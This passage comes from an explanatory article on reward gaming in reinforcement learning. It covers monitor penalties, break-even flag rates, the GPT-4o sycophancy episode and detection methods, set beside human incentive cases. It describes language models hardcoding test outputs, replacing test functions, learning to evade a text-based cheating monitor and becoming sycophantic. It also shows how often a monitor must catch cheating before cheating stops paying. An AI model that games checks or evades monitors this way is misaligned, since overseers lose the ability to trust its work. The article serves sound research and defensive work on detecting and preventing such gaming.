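A gate also increases the reward for fooling the correctness check. Passing the check raises a short wrong answer's score by 2 under the gate but by only 1 under the sum. If every answer in a group fails the check, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

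Gates can also work in the other direction. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained models to complete tasks within a budget of tokens, steps or calls to software. One of their schemes rewards success only if the model stays within budget. Once the model goes over, its reward is 0 whatever it does, so it has no incentive to limit further use. Another scheme gives -1 for going over budget, even if the model completes the task, so giving up within budget, which earns 0, scores higher than succeeding over budget.

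Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives and found that none was best overall. The fixed reward of -1 generally produced the best compliance with budgets. A penalty that grew smoothly with the overrun most often produced the highest rate of success within budget.

With a constraint, the designer chooses the limit and the program finds the penalty. After each batch of answers, it updates λ by a rule such as

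λ ← max(0, λ + η(v - d))

where v is the share of answers that break the limit, d is the share allowed, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If 30% of answers are too long, the limit is 10% and η is 0.5, λ rises by 0.1. Once the share falls below 10%, λ starts to fall. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out a version of this rule for use with GRPO. The designer still has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), loosening the limit on harmful content made a model more helpful but less harmless.

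At any given moment, λ is a weight. When λ is 1, every entry in the constraint column is 1 less than the entry for the sum, so the two produce the same advantages under GRPO. GRPO's problem with division therefore affects constraints too. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that raising the penalty for one constraint also changes how strongly training responds to the main reward and to the other constraints. Like Liu and colleagues, they normalise each term before adding the terms together. This made learning more stable in a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged.

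A constraint also permits the agent a certain rate of violations. The agent gains nothing by staying below that rate, and it does best to break the limit where doing so raises its reward most. If one question in ten is hard and up to 10% of answers may be overlong, the model can write an overlong answer to every hard question. Lamb and colleagues point out that if one constraint covers many budgets, an agent can exceed the tight ones and make up for it on the looser ones. They therefore set a separate limit and penalty for each budget. In one version, they also cap the penalty at 1, so that succeeding over budget never earns less than failing within it.

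### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in the mix of rewards made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic in an update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

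OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a new reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing one stays the same. Under GRPO, for example, adding a second reward that is unrelated to the first but varies just as much raises the standard deviation of the total by a factor of 1.41, which reduces the first reward's influence on the advantage to 71% of what it was. OpenAI's account doesn't give its training algorithm or reward weights, so this example only illustrates the mechanism. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

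The tests before release missed the problem for different reasons:

- The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy.

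OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode looks like an interaction effect, but OpenAI's account does not establish that it was one. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have shown whether a single change was enough to cause it. Finding out would require removing the changes one at a time and measuring sycophancy after each removal.

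OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it approves new models. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' views, even when the numerical results look good, and to let some volunteers try certain updates before release.

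## Penalties for detected cheating

A designer who finds a model cheating on its tests can keep the reward for passing and add a penalty for every answer that a monitor flags. The monitor may be a person, a program or another model. Because the penalty depends on the flag, training favours answers that pass the tests and are rarely flagged, including both honest solutions and any kind of cheating that the monitor tends to miss. OpenAI's confession training avoids this problem by leaving the reward for the main answer unchanged.

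### The break-even flag rate

Suppose a pass adds 1 to the reward and a flag subtracts 2. Cheating always passes, while an honest attempt passes 30% of the time and is never flagged.

| What the agent does | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats in a way the monitor usually catches | 100% | 90% | 1 - 1.8 = -0.8 |
| Cheats in a way the monitor usually misses | 100% | 20% | 1 - 0.4 = 0.6 |
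| Tries honestly | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |

If the monitor flags cheating with probability q, cheating has the higher expected reward when 1 - 2q > 0.3, or q < 0.35. This threshold is much like the audit rate at which a factory worker starts to report defects. An agent that moved from the first row to the second would trigger 78% fewer flags but cheat just as often, so a drop in flags is poor evidence that the penalty works.

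This cheating is not an interaction effect under the removal test, because it would earn even more reward without the penalty. The penalty only changes which kind of cheating earns the most.

More generally, if honest attempts pass with probability h and a flag costs λ, the break-even rate is

(1 - h)/λ

With a penalty of 2, the monitor has to catch 5% of cheating to remove the incentive to cheat on problems that the agent solves 90% of the time, but 50% on problems it can never solve. If the penalty is below 1, even a perfect monitor can't make cheating on an unsolvable problem worse than failing honestly.

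A larger penalty lowers the break-even rate, but it also means that each false flag takes more reward away from honest work. If the monitor flags honest attempts with probability f, those attempts earn h - λf on average, and the break-even rate rises by f. With a penalty of 2 and false flags on 10% of honest attempts, honest work earns 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the monitor has to catch 45% of cheating. At 15%, honest work earns nothing, so the agent would do as well by submitting a blank answer. With a penalty of 10, a false-flag rate of 3% is enough to reduce the reward for honest work to zero.

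### Fewer audits in a call centre

The break-even calculation predicts that some people will start cheating when audits become rarer. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested this at a US telemarketing company whose employees asked people for donations. The study covered 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. The employees earned a salary plus a bonus for beating their targets, and they knew the company checked some of their calls.

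Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, records that the company cut its audit rate from 10% to 5% for 14 weeks. At four of its 16 sites, it actually raised the rate to 25% but told staff about only a random selection of the audits, so they still saw a rate of 5%. This let the researchers observe more of the cheating than the employees had reason to expect.

The measure of cheating was the ratio of suspicious calls to good ones. When audits became rarer, a sizeable share of employees quickly and sharply increased their cheating, but many others did not respond. The estimated difference in response between the two groups was 78%. Those who cheated more tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring.

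An employee who did not cheat more when the risk of discovery fell from 10% to 5% may still have been acting selfishly. The 5% risk may have been enough to deter him, or he may already have been cheating at 10%. The link between employees' attitudes and their responses suggests that selfish calculation is not the whole explanation, although the researchers did not assign those attitudes at random.

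Monitoring can also affect behaviour that nobody is checking. In another field experiment, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, students did a job that involved identifying euro coins. Monitoring improved their work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made them less punctual however harsh the penalties were.

### Penalising a model that writes code

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested penalties on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, as it learned to solve programming-contest problems. The model had up to three tries at each problem and earned a reward of 1 if its program passed the visible tests. It could not edit the tests, but it could cheat by writing a program that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected outputs. Its instructions said this would count as success. When the instructions did not say this, it cheated in only 0.9% of attempts.

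The HACKTRACE monitor is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states as it writes and gives a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when cheating is more likely. The penalty was this score multiplied by a weight. During 120 steps of GRPO training, the researchers regularly tested the model on 60 new problems, and another language model judged which of the passing solutions were cheats. The table shows the results when some training problems had a faulty test that no honest solution could pass.

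| Penalty weight | Cheating share of passing solutions | Honest passes as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

Across all the settings that Jiang and colleagues tried, the cheating share was 82–91% without a penalty and 1–5% with a penalty weight of 2 or 10. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, but many of these programs still had bugs. Only 16–17% of attempts were honest and also passed hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty.

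The penalty weight of 0.5 did not stop the cheating, even though the monitor recognised it. The monitor gave passing cheats an average score of 0.88, so their average reward was still 1 - 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, compared with about -0.08 for failed attempts. Cheating therefore remained the best option on the problems with faulty tests. Longer training with this weight raised the cheating share to 95%. With a weight of 1, the share eventually fell to zero.

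Models can learn to avoid a monitor when its flags affect their reward. Jiang and colleagues saw this with a penalty based on a simple classifier that used only the wording of the finished files. The penalty, with a weight of 10, worked well for the first 120 steps. On new problems, 4.7% of passing solutions were cheats, the same rate as one version of HACKTRACE and higher than the other's 1.5%.

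Over the next 120 steps, cheats made up 46% of the passing solutions to training problems under the text-based penalty, but 1.5% under HACKTRACE. The text-based figure for new problems is less certain. The paper gives it as 13–14% in one place and 19.8% in another, and the margin of error is wide, from 0.5% to 47.6%, because a few runs produced most of the cheating. A penalty based on 22 simple features of the code and tests kept the share at 1.2%, so a monitor can remain useful without reading a model's internal states.

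### When the penalty falls on honest work

Jiang and colleagues also tried a monitor that appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" to each finished solution, then reads the model's internal state. With a weight of 10, it suppressed cheating about as well as HACKTRACE. But late in the first 120 steps it gave honest passing solutions an average score of 0.2, so they lost 2 points when a pass earned only 1. Under HACKTRACE they lost 0.05 points. The researchers then continued ten pairs of runs and measured what the model submitted for new problems.

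| Share of all attempts | Step 120 | Step 240 | Step 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACKTRACE: honest passes | 24.3% | 26.7% | 21.8% |
| HACKTRACE: no program submitted | 26% | 17% | 21% |
| Truthfulness question: honest passes | 18.5% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| Truthfulness question: no program submitted | 41% | 74% | 90% |

Cheating was close to zero under both monitors, so a designer who tracked only cheating would have rated them equally, even though one had almost stopped the model from writing programs. This matches the blank-page prediction, but individual runs varied widely, and one of the ten HACKTRACE runs also ended with almost all submissions empty.

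The problem was this monitor's training labels rather than the truthfulness question itself. The labels were incomplete and marked some failed attempts to cheat as honest. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the monitor on fuller labels, the model kept an honest pass rate of 26% late in training, and cheating made up 0.5% of passing solutions.

### Screening and inoculation prompting

*Steering RL Training*, a blog post about a similar experiment, compares penalties with two other methods. Screening removes flagged answers from the training update, so they don't make similar answers more or less likely. Inoculation prompting needs no monitor. During training, the designer adds an instruction that encourages or permits the cheating, then removes it after training. The designer hopes the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave honestly when the instruction is absent.

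In the experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems with a reward of 3 for a correct solution and 0.5 for the right format. A loophole let the model replace the function that tested its code. The model almost never tried this before training, but in every run without an intervention it discovered the loophole within about 100 steps. The table shows how often the model cheated on new problems after training, with three runs for each method.

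| Method | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | None | 79% cheating |
| Penalty of 3 | Always correct | About 0% |
| Screening | Always correct | 0.9% |
| Penalty of 3 | Correct 90% of the time | 15% on average; one run learned to cheat |
| Penalty of 3 | Classifier reading internal states, correct 80% of the time | 0% |
| Screening | The same kind of classifier | One run learned to cheat |
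| Inoculation prompting | None | From low rates to almost constant cheating |

Some cheating got through screening even with a perfect monitor, because the monitor flagged only wrong solutions that passed by replacing the test function. The model also wrote correct solutions that replaced the function unnecessarily, and these stayed in the training data and became more common.

The post explains the failed penalty run with a break-even calculation. A flagged cheat kept the 0.5 for format, and a missed one earned 3.5. With 90% flagged, cheating earned on average

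0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong solution earned only 0.5. Because the penalty only cancelled the reward for correctness, a flagged cheat earned the same as an honest failure, and a missed cheat earned more. On problems the model could not solve, the break-even flag rate was therefore 100%. According to the post, a penalty of 4 would have cut the average reward for cheating to -0.1. The break-even rate would then have been 75%, but each false flag would also have taken away more reward.

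False flags reduced performance in these experiments, and models trained with less accurate monitors solved fewer problems. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than those trained with penalties, though more of the screening runs learned to cheat. The rankings are tentative because each method had only three runs. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40–60%, so an average of 15% mainly reflects one run with a high rate.

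Inoculation prompting gave the least reliable protection, and the instruction that reduced cheating most also harmed coding performance most. According to the post, Anthropic had successfully used the method to stop a model that learned to cheat from misbehaving more widely, but this experiment did not test that use.

### Writing new penalties during training

All these monitors look for kinds of cheating that the designer already knows about. Cheating is harder to define in advance in counselling or creative writing. Training there often relies on a reward model that predicts which response people would prefer, and the policy can exploit any feature that the reward model scores too highly.

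*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) proposes Dynalize, a method that adds penalties as reward-gaming habits appear. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can propose one new penalty. A judge then checks every response against the active penalties and subtracts 0.5 for each one that applies. Dynalize retires a penalty once the sampled responses stop triggering it.

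The researchers trained a larger Qwen model for 200 steps with and without these penalties. They scored it on MindEval, a test of mental health support conversations, and EQ-Bench, a test of creative writing. The table gives average scores for steps 150–200, with the best score at any point in brackets.

| Training reward | MindEval | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.39 (3.69) | 56.0 (58.9) |
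| Reward model with Dynalize | 3.84 (3.92) | 60.8 (62.1) |

Without the penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the test scores fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Stopping training at the best point would have recovered about two thirds of the difference in counselling and three fifths in creative writing, but finding that point would have required an outside test.

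Some of the most common habits persisted at low rates despite the penalties. Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model by retraining it on about 15,000 new comparisons that marked the known habits as worse. The policy still gamed the retrained model, mostly through different habits. Dynalize can adapt to new habits, but only after they have appeared in several of the sampled responses. Training may already have been rewarding them by then.

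## How designers detect gaming before and after a scheme starts

Designers can find some kinds of gaming before anyone acts under a scheme by working out what it rewards, rather than waiting for gaming to appear, as Dynalize does. Other kinds show up only in records of what agents do.

### Totalling the payoffs

The simplest check is a table with a row for each behaviour and a column for each rule. In this invented example, a delivery firm awards its couriers up to 10 points per parcel for speed and 10 for a customer's signature. The firm detects one in five forged signatures and awards no points for those it detects.

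| What the courier does | Speed | Signature (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the parcel and gets a signature | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Forges the signature and leaves the parcel outside | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Throws the parcel over the gate | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The speed rule rewards throwing the parcel over the gate most, and the signature rule rewards handing it over most. Forging the signature ranks second under each rule but first when the two rewards are added together, so a designer who checked only which behaviour each rule rewards most would miss it.

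The table also needs a column for any procedure that changes what agents earn, even if it pays nobody, like the line stop in the factory. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend checking the list of rules for outcomes that no rule covers and outcomes that two rules cover. If no rule covers passengers' comfort, the agent can ignore it. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs penalises the same damage to the car twice.

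The weakness of this method is that the table includes only the behaviours somebody thought of.

### How much progress buys a crash

The weights in a summed reward determine how much of one term offsets another. If a self-driving car gains 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 50 for a crash, then 50 metres of progress offset one crash. Knox and colleagues worked out the trade-offs that published driving rewards imply.

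One of these rewards comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. The car earns 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 0.00002 if a collision destroys it and 2 if it moves fully into the wrong lane. Suppose it reaches 60 km/h, drives half of a 1 km route, then swerves into the other lane and wrecks itself. Its return is

500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002

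or about 501. A car that stays parked gets 0, and one that completes the route gets 1,003.

At these weights, the reward for 2 metres of progress offsets the penalty for the swerve, and the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre offsets the penalty for the crash. The crash lowers the car's score mainly by ending the run, so the car gets no reward for the remaining 500 metres. This loss shrinks as the car approaches its destination, and one metre before the end, the same crash would lower the score by only 3 points.

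Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine rewards, one of which was for a racing game. Seven of the nine gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. They had to assume some details, such as the length of the route, but changing that length would not reverse a result like 501 against 0.

Under the other two rewards, the parked car scored higher than the crashed one, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. In one of these rewards, for crossing a road junction, the car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 if it crashes and earns 1 if it gets across. They assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a waiting car runs out of time after 20 seconds.

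| What the car does | Return |
|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 1 - 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | -10 - 0.1 = -10.1 |
| Waits until time runs out | -1 |

If a share p of its attempts succeed, driving and waiting have the same average return when

0.8p - 10.1(1 - p) = -1

This gives p = 0.835, or about five safe crossings for each crash. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, the reward favours driving unless the car crashes more than once every 110 metres.

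A designer can also use this calculation to choose the penalty. If the car makes n safe crossings for each crash, a penalty of 1.8n + 0.9 makes driving and waiting equally rewarding. To make the car wait if it would crash more than once in 1,000 km (50,000 crossings), the designer has to set the penalty at about 90,000 instead of 10.

Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving with one crash every 1.02 km scored better than not driving. According to Knox and colleagues, that crash rate is about 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

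One objection is that a severe penalty early in training may teach the car never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car's driving improves. They also asked research teams how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight that answered had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the agent drove well. Tuning this way can hide a bad exchange rate, because the tuned reward may suit only one learning algorithm or one length of training.

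### Scoring a cheat beside an honest attempt

The designer can also write a cheating policy by hand and compare its score with an honest policy's. In Osei's cleaning simulation, the policy that covered the dirt scored 24.0 and the one that delivered it scored 23.9. Even a near tie is a warning, because training may then produce whichever policy is easier to learn.

Engineers can do the same with a language model's reward by scoring a few invented answers before any training. If accuracy, format and length earn equal rewards, they would see that a wrong guess that meets the format and length criteria scores higher than a correct answer that meets neither.

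If an agent has done something undesirable, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a record of that run and changing only the bad part. If the original has a higher return than the corrected version, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

### Letting learning agents search the rules

Learning agents can find cheats the designer did not think of. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A separate learning system, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket. Both the agents and the planner start with no knowledge of economics. The agents learn to do well under the taxes while the planner learns to balance equality against productivity.

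The agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods. This can reduce their total tax if, for example, the rate is 40% on the first 50 of income in each period and 20% on anything above that.

| Income in two periods | Tax in the first | Tax in the second | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, then 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 0, then 100 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

This is an interaction effect between the lower rate and the separate tax periods. Both people would pay 40 if there were a single rate of 40%, or if the government taxed the two periods together and doubled the bracket to 100.

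The planner was learning at the same time, so it could adapt its tax rates to the avoidance. Zheng and colleagues report that the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% compared with the Saez formula, a standard method from tax economics. A later paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports gains of over 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten in one version of the economy.

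When Zheng and colleagues tried one of the learned tax schedules on paid human participants, it did about as well as the Saez formula on that trade-off, and better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The simulated taxpayers were useful for finding loopholes, but the size of the gain did not carry over to people.

Designers can use a short training run to search for loopholes in a language model's reward scheme. In the *Steering RL Training* experiment, a trial run of about 100 steps would have exposed the loophole before the main training began.

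A search that finds no cheat is weaker evidence than one that finds a cheat, because a learner can miss a cheat that would increase its reward, just as the robot arm of Popov and colleagues missed the reward for stacking. A proxy that looks harmless may also fail only after longer training.

The simulation may also be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if the set of possible policies is large enough, there will almost always be cases where one policy does better than another in an imperfect simulation but worse in reality. Simulated taxpayers may therefore find tricks that would fail in a real economy and miss others that would work.

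### Certifying a reward in advance

All these checks look for two policies that the proxy reward and the true objective rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues made this the formal definition of hackability. Let J1(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward, and J2(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π' for which

J1(π) < J1(π') and J2(π) > J2(π')

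An agent can game a proxy reward if switching from one policy to another raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Whether two rewards are unhackable depends on which policies the designer considers. Skalse and colleagues first consider every policy that chooses actions based on the current situation, including policies that choose at random, and they assume a finite number of situations and actions. They prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Their abstract mentions only the second case.

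The proof uses visit counts, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later visits given less weight. A policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action. Small changes to a policy's action probabilities can shift its visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards rank policies identically or one gives every policy the same return, at least one of these shifts raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

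In the cleaning robot example, rewarding only the attic and the bedroom was safe when the robot followed fixed plans. The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot instead cleans each room with some probability. For example, if it becomes 10 percentage points more likely to clean the bedroom and 20 points less likely to clean the kitchen, its average proxy reward rises by 0.1 while the average number of clean rooms falls by 0.1.

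So nobody can certify an imperfect reward as safe for every policy. It would have to rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, and a designer who could write such a reward would not need a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training is unlikely to produce. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would get a low proxy reward and a high true one, but no robot will discover how to do this while learning to wash dishes. Showing that a reward is hackable therefore establishes that gaming is possible, but not much about how likely it is.

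Considering fewer policies helps only in some cases. The theorem still holds if the designer considers only policies that come close to the best return, or only those that nearly always choose the same action, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

Skalse and colleagues present a theorem that, for any reward and any finite set of policies, there is a second reward that ranks the policies differently, is not constant and is unhackable with the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward must rank the policies in order along the line, in the reverse order or all equally, so no second reward can meet all three requirements.

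This result covers the finite set of all policies that never choose at random. But it shows only that some safe proxy exists, and the designer's own proxy may not be safe. Checking every policy is also impractical, because an agent that chooses among four actions in each of 25 situations has 4^25 such policies, or about a million billion.

A more practical restriction is to keep the trained policy close to one that the designer already trusts, called the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out what this guarantees. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards when the agent follows the reference policy. Let g be the new policy's gain in average proxy reward, and let D measure how far its visit counts have moved from those of the reference policy. They prove that the gain in true reward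 is at least

rg - √(1 - r²) × √(D - g²)

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and g is 0.5. If D is 0.3, the true reward must rise by at least 0.12. If D is 0.5, the formula guarantees only that it will not fall by more than 0.1. Whether the same proxy gain guarantees a rise in the true reward therefore depends on how much the agent's behaviour has changed.

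The guarantee requires that the new policy do only things the reference policy sometimes does. It also requires a value for r, which the designer can estimate only by measuring the true objective on at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

### What to record after launch

Once a scheme is running, the designer should log each reward term separately. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on maths, accuracy collapsed while the total reward rose, so someone watching only the total would have thought training was going well.

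A designer who logs each reward term separately still can't tell from the logs when an agent is gaming a single term. Osei's sensor, for example, recorded a high count of clean squares whether the robot had removed the dirt or covered it. The designer therefore also needs a measure of the true objective that doesn't affect anyone's reward, like the secret inspections in the Chinese factories. OpenAI had no such measure of sycophancy when it approved the GPT-4o update.

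Such measures are usually expensive, but checking a random sample of outcomes may be enough. If 90% of outcomes are normally good, the result from a sample of 100 has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The sample would usually reveal a fall to 80%, but not a fall to 88%. The designer must avoid repeatedly adjusting the scheme to improve this measure, or the measure will become another target.

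Rules with a threshold can produce a detectable pattern called bunching, in which unusually many results fall just on the profitable side. Suppose a firm pays each depot a bonus for delivering at least 95% of its parcels on time. Before the bonus, about 20 depots fell into each one-point band near 95%. Afterwards, 6 depots report between 94% and 95%, and 34 report between 95% and 96%. About 14 depots seem to have moved from just below the threshold to just above it.

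Some of these depots may have worked harder, while others may have altered their records. The firm could find out by asking a sample of customers when their parcels arrived. If the depots just above the line deliver as many late parcels as those just below it, the improvement is probably only in the records.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for signs that teachers in Chicago had changed their pupils' test answers. They combined two signs. One was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as the same run appearing on many pupils' papers. The other was a sharp rise in a class's scores one year, followed by a fall the next. The scores fall back because changing pupils' answers teaches them nothing. A good teacher can also produce a sharp rise, but her pupils should keep more of what they gained.

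Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. When the city later retested some classes under tighter control, scores fell sharply in the classes Jacob and Levitt suspected of cheating. Classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept most of their gains.

### Evaluator stress tests

Designers can stress-test whatever assigns the score by changing something that should not matter, such as the formatting of an answer, and checking whether the score changes. If headings and bullet points raise a judge's score for an otherwise identical answer, a model can gain reward by adding them.

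In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) propose this method for both reinforcement learning agents and language models. They report that, for reinforcement learning agents, 78.4% of the test's flags were correct (precision) and the test caught 81.7% of gaming episodes (recall).

These figures are weak evidence for the stress test. The first version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), gives the same two figures for a different method, which combined six detectors and had no stress test.

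That version covers 15,247 training episodes from 15 simulated environments and five learning algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged that 21.3% of them involved gaming. The detectors looked for different signs:

- The proxy reward was unusually high compared with the true reward.
- The correlation between the two rewards had dropped.
- The agent's sequence of actions was unusual.
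- The agent's score was outside the plausible range.
- The pattern of rewards was abnormal.
- Something had interfered with the program that calculated the reward.

The first two detectors need the true reward, which is easy to get in a simulation but often unavailable elsewhere. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a well-defined true objective. Removing either of the first two detectors reduced overall accuracy more than removing any of the others, so a designer without a measure of the true objective should expect worse results.

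The paper also contradicts itself by describing all 2,156 labelled episodes as free of gaming in one place and reporting gaming in 21.3% of them in another.

Gaming usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800, once the agents were capable enough to find exploits. It developed gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. A designer who samples only occasionally could miss a sudden change for some time.

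### When most flags are wrong

When gaming is rare, most of the episodes a detector flags can be honest, even if its error rates are low. Suppose 2% of 10,000 episodes involve gaming, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of honest episodes. It would flag 190 gamed episodes and 490 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
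| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flags (28%) are correct, so if the designer penalised every flagged episode, most of the penalties would fall on honest work. An episode without a flag has only about a 0.1% chance of involving gaming.

In general, if a share b of episodes involve gaming, and the detector flags a share c of those and a share f of honest episodes, the share of flags that are correct is

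bc/(bc + (1 - b)f)

The precision that Shihab and colleagues report therefore applies only where gaming is about as common as in their labelled episodes. Their figures imply that the detectors flagged about 6% of honest episodes. If only 2% of episodes involved gaming, about 21% of flags would be correct instead of 78%. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold would raise precision to 85–90% and lower recall to 65–70%. Even with that threshold, only 30–40% of flags would be correct if 2% of episodes involved gaming.

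The share of flags that are correct also falls as a scheme improves and cheating becomes rarer. In the HACKTRACE experiments, over 80% of passing solutions were cheats when there was no penalty. At a rate of 80%, 99% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct. If a penalty then reduced cheating to 2%, only 28% would be correct. A designer who checked the detector only at the start of training would trust it too much later on.

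A second check on the flagged episodes can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 180 of the 190 gaming episodes again but only about 25 of the 490 honest ones, so about 88% of the episodes flagged twice would involve gaming. The second check adds little if the same unusual honest behaviour triggers both. Jacob and Levitt's two signs work well together because a good teacher may cause a sharp rise in scores but is unlikely to also cause identical runs of answers.

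Even when individual flags are unreliable, their number can help the designer estimate how common gaming is. If a share q of all episodes receive a flag, the estimated rate of gaming is

(q - f)/(c - f)

In the example, this is (0.068 - 0.05)/(0.95 - 0.05) = 0.02, the correct rate. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the designer wrongly believed that the detector flags 6% of honest episodes instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 0.9%. The designer should therefore measure the false-flag rate on a random sample of episodes that people have checked, and measure it again when the agent's behaviour changes.

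## How well human incentive failures predict reward gaming in reinforcement learning

Checking a detector against a hand-inspected sample works for both teachers and language models. Other lessons from workplaces are harder to transfer because they depend on how people respond to pay. The table matches the parts of a workplace incentive scheme with their counterparts in reinforcement learning.

| Organisation | Reinforcement learning | Main difference |
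|---|---|---|
| Pay | Reward | A worker wants money before he takes the job. Reward changes the network that chooses the actions. |
| Effort | Action | Effort tires a worker. An action costs a learner only what the designer charges for it. |
| Audit | Monitor | The threat of an audit can deter a worker. A monitor's flags usually have to change the reward during training. |
| Contract revision | Retraining | A worker can refuse new terms. A designer can restore an earlier copy of the model. |

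### Contracts and rewards with gaps

A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and thinking through more of them takes time. Some contract terms depend on facts that a court can't verify, just as current training methods can't learn some goals from a reward. People who write contracts or reward functions may also leave a question open on purpose, planning to revise the scheme when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

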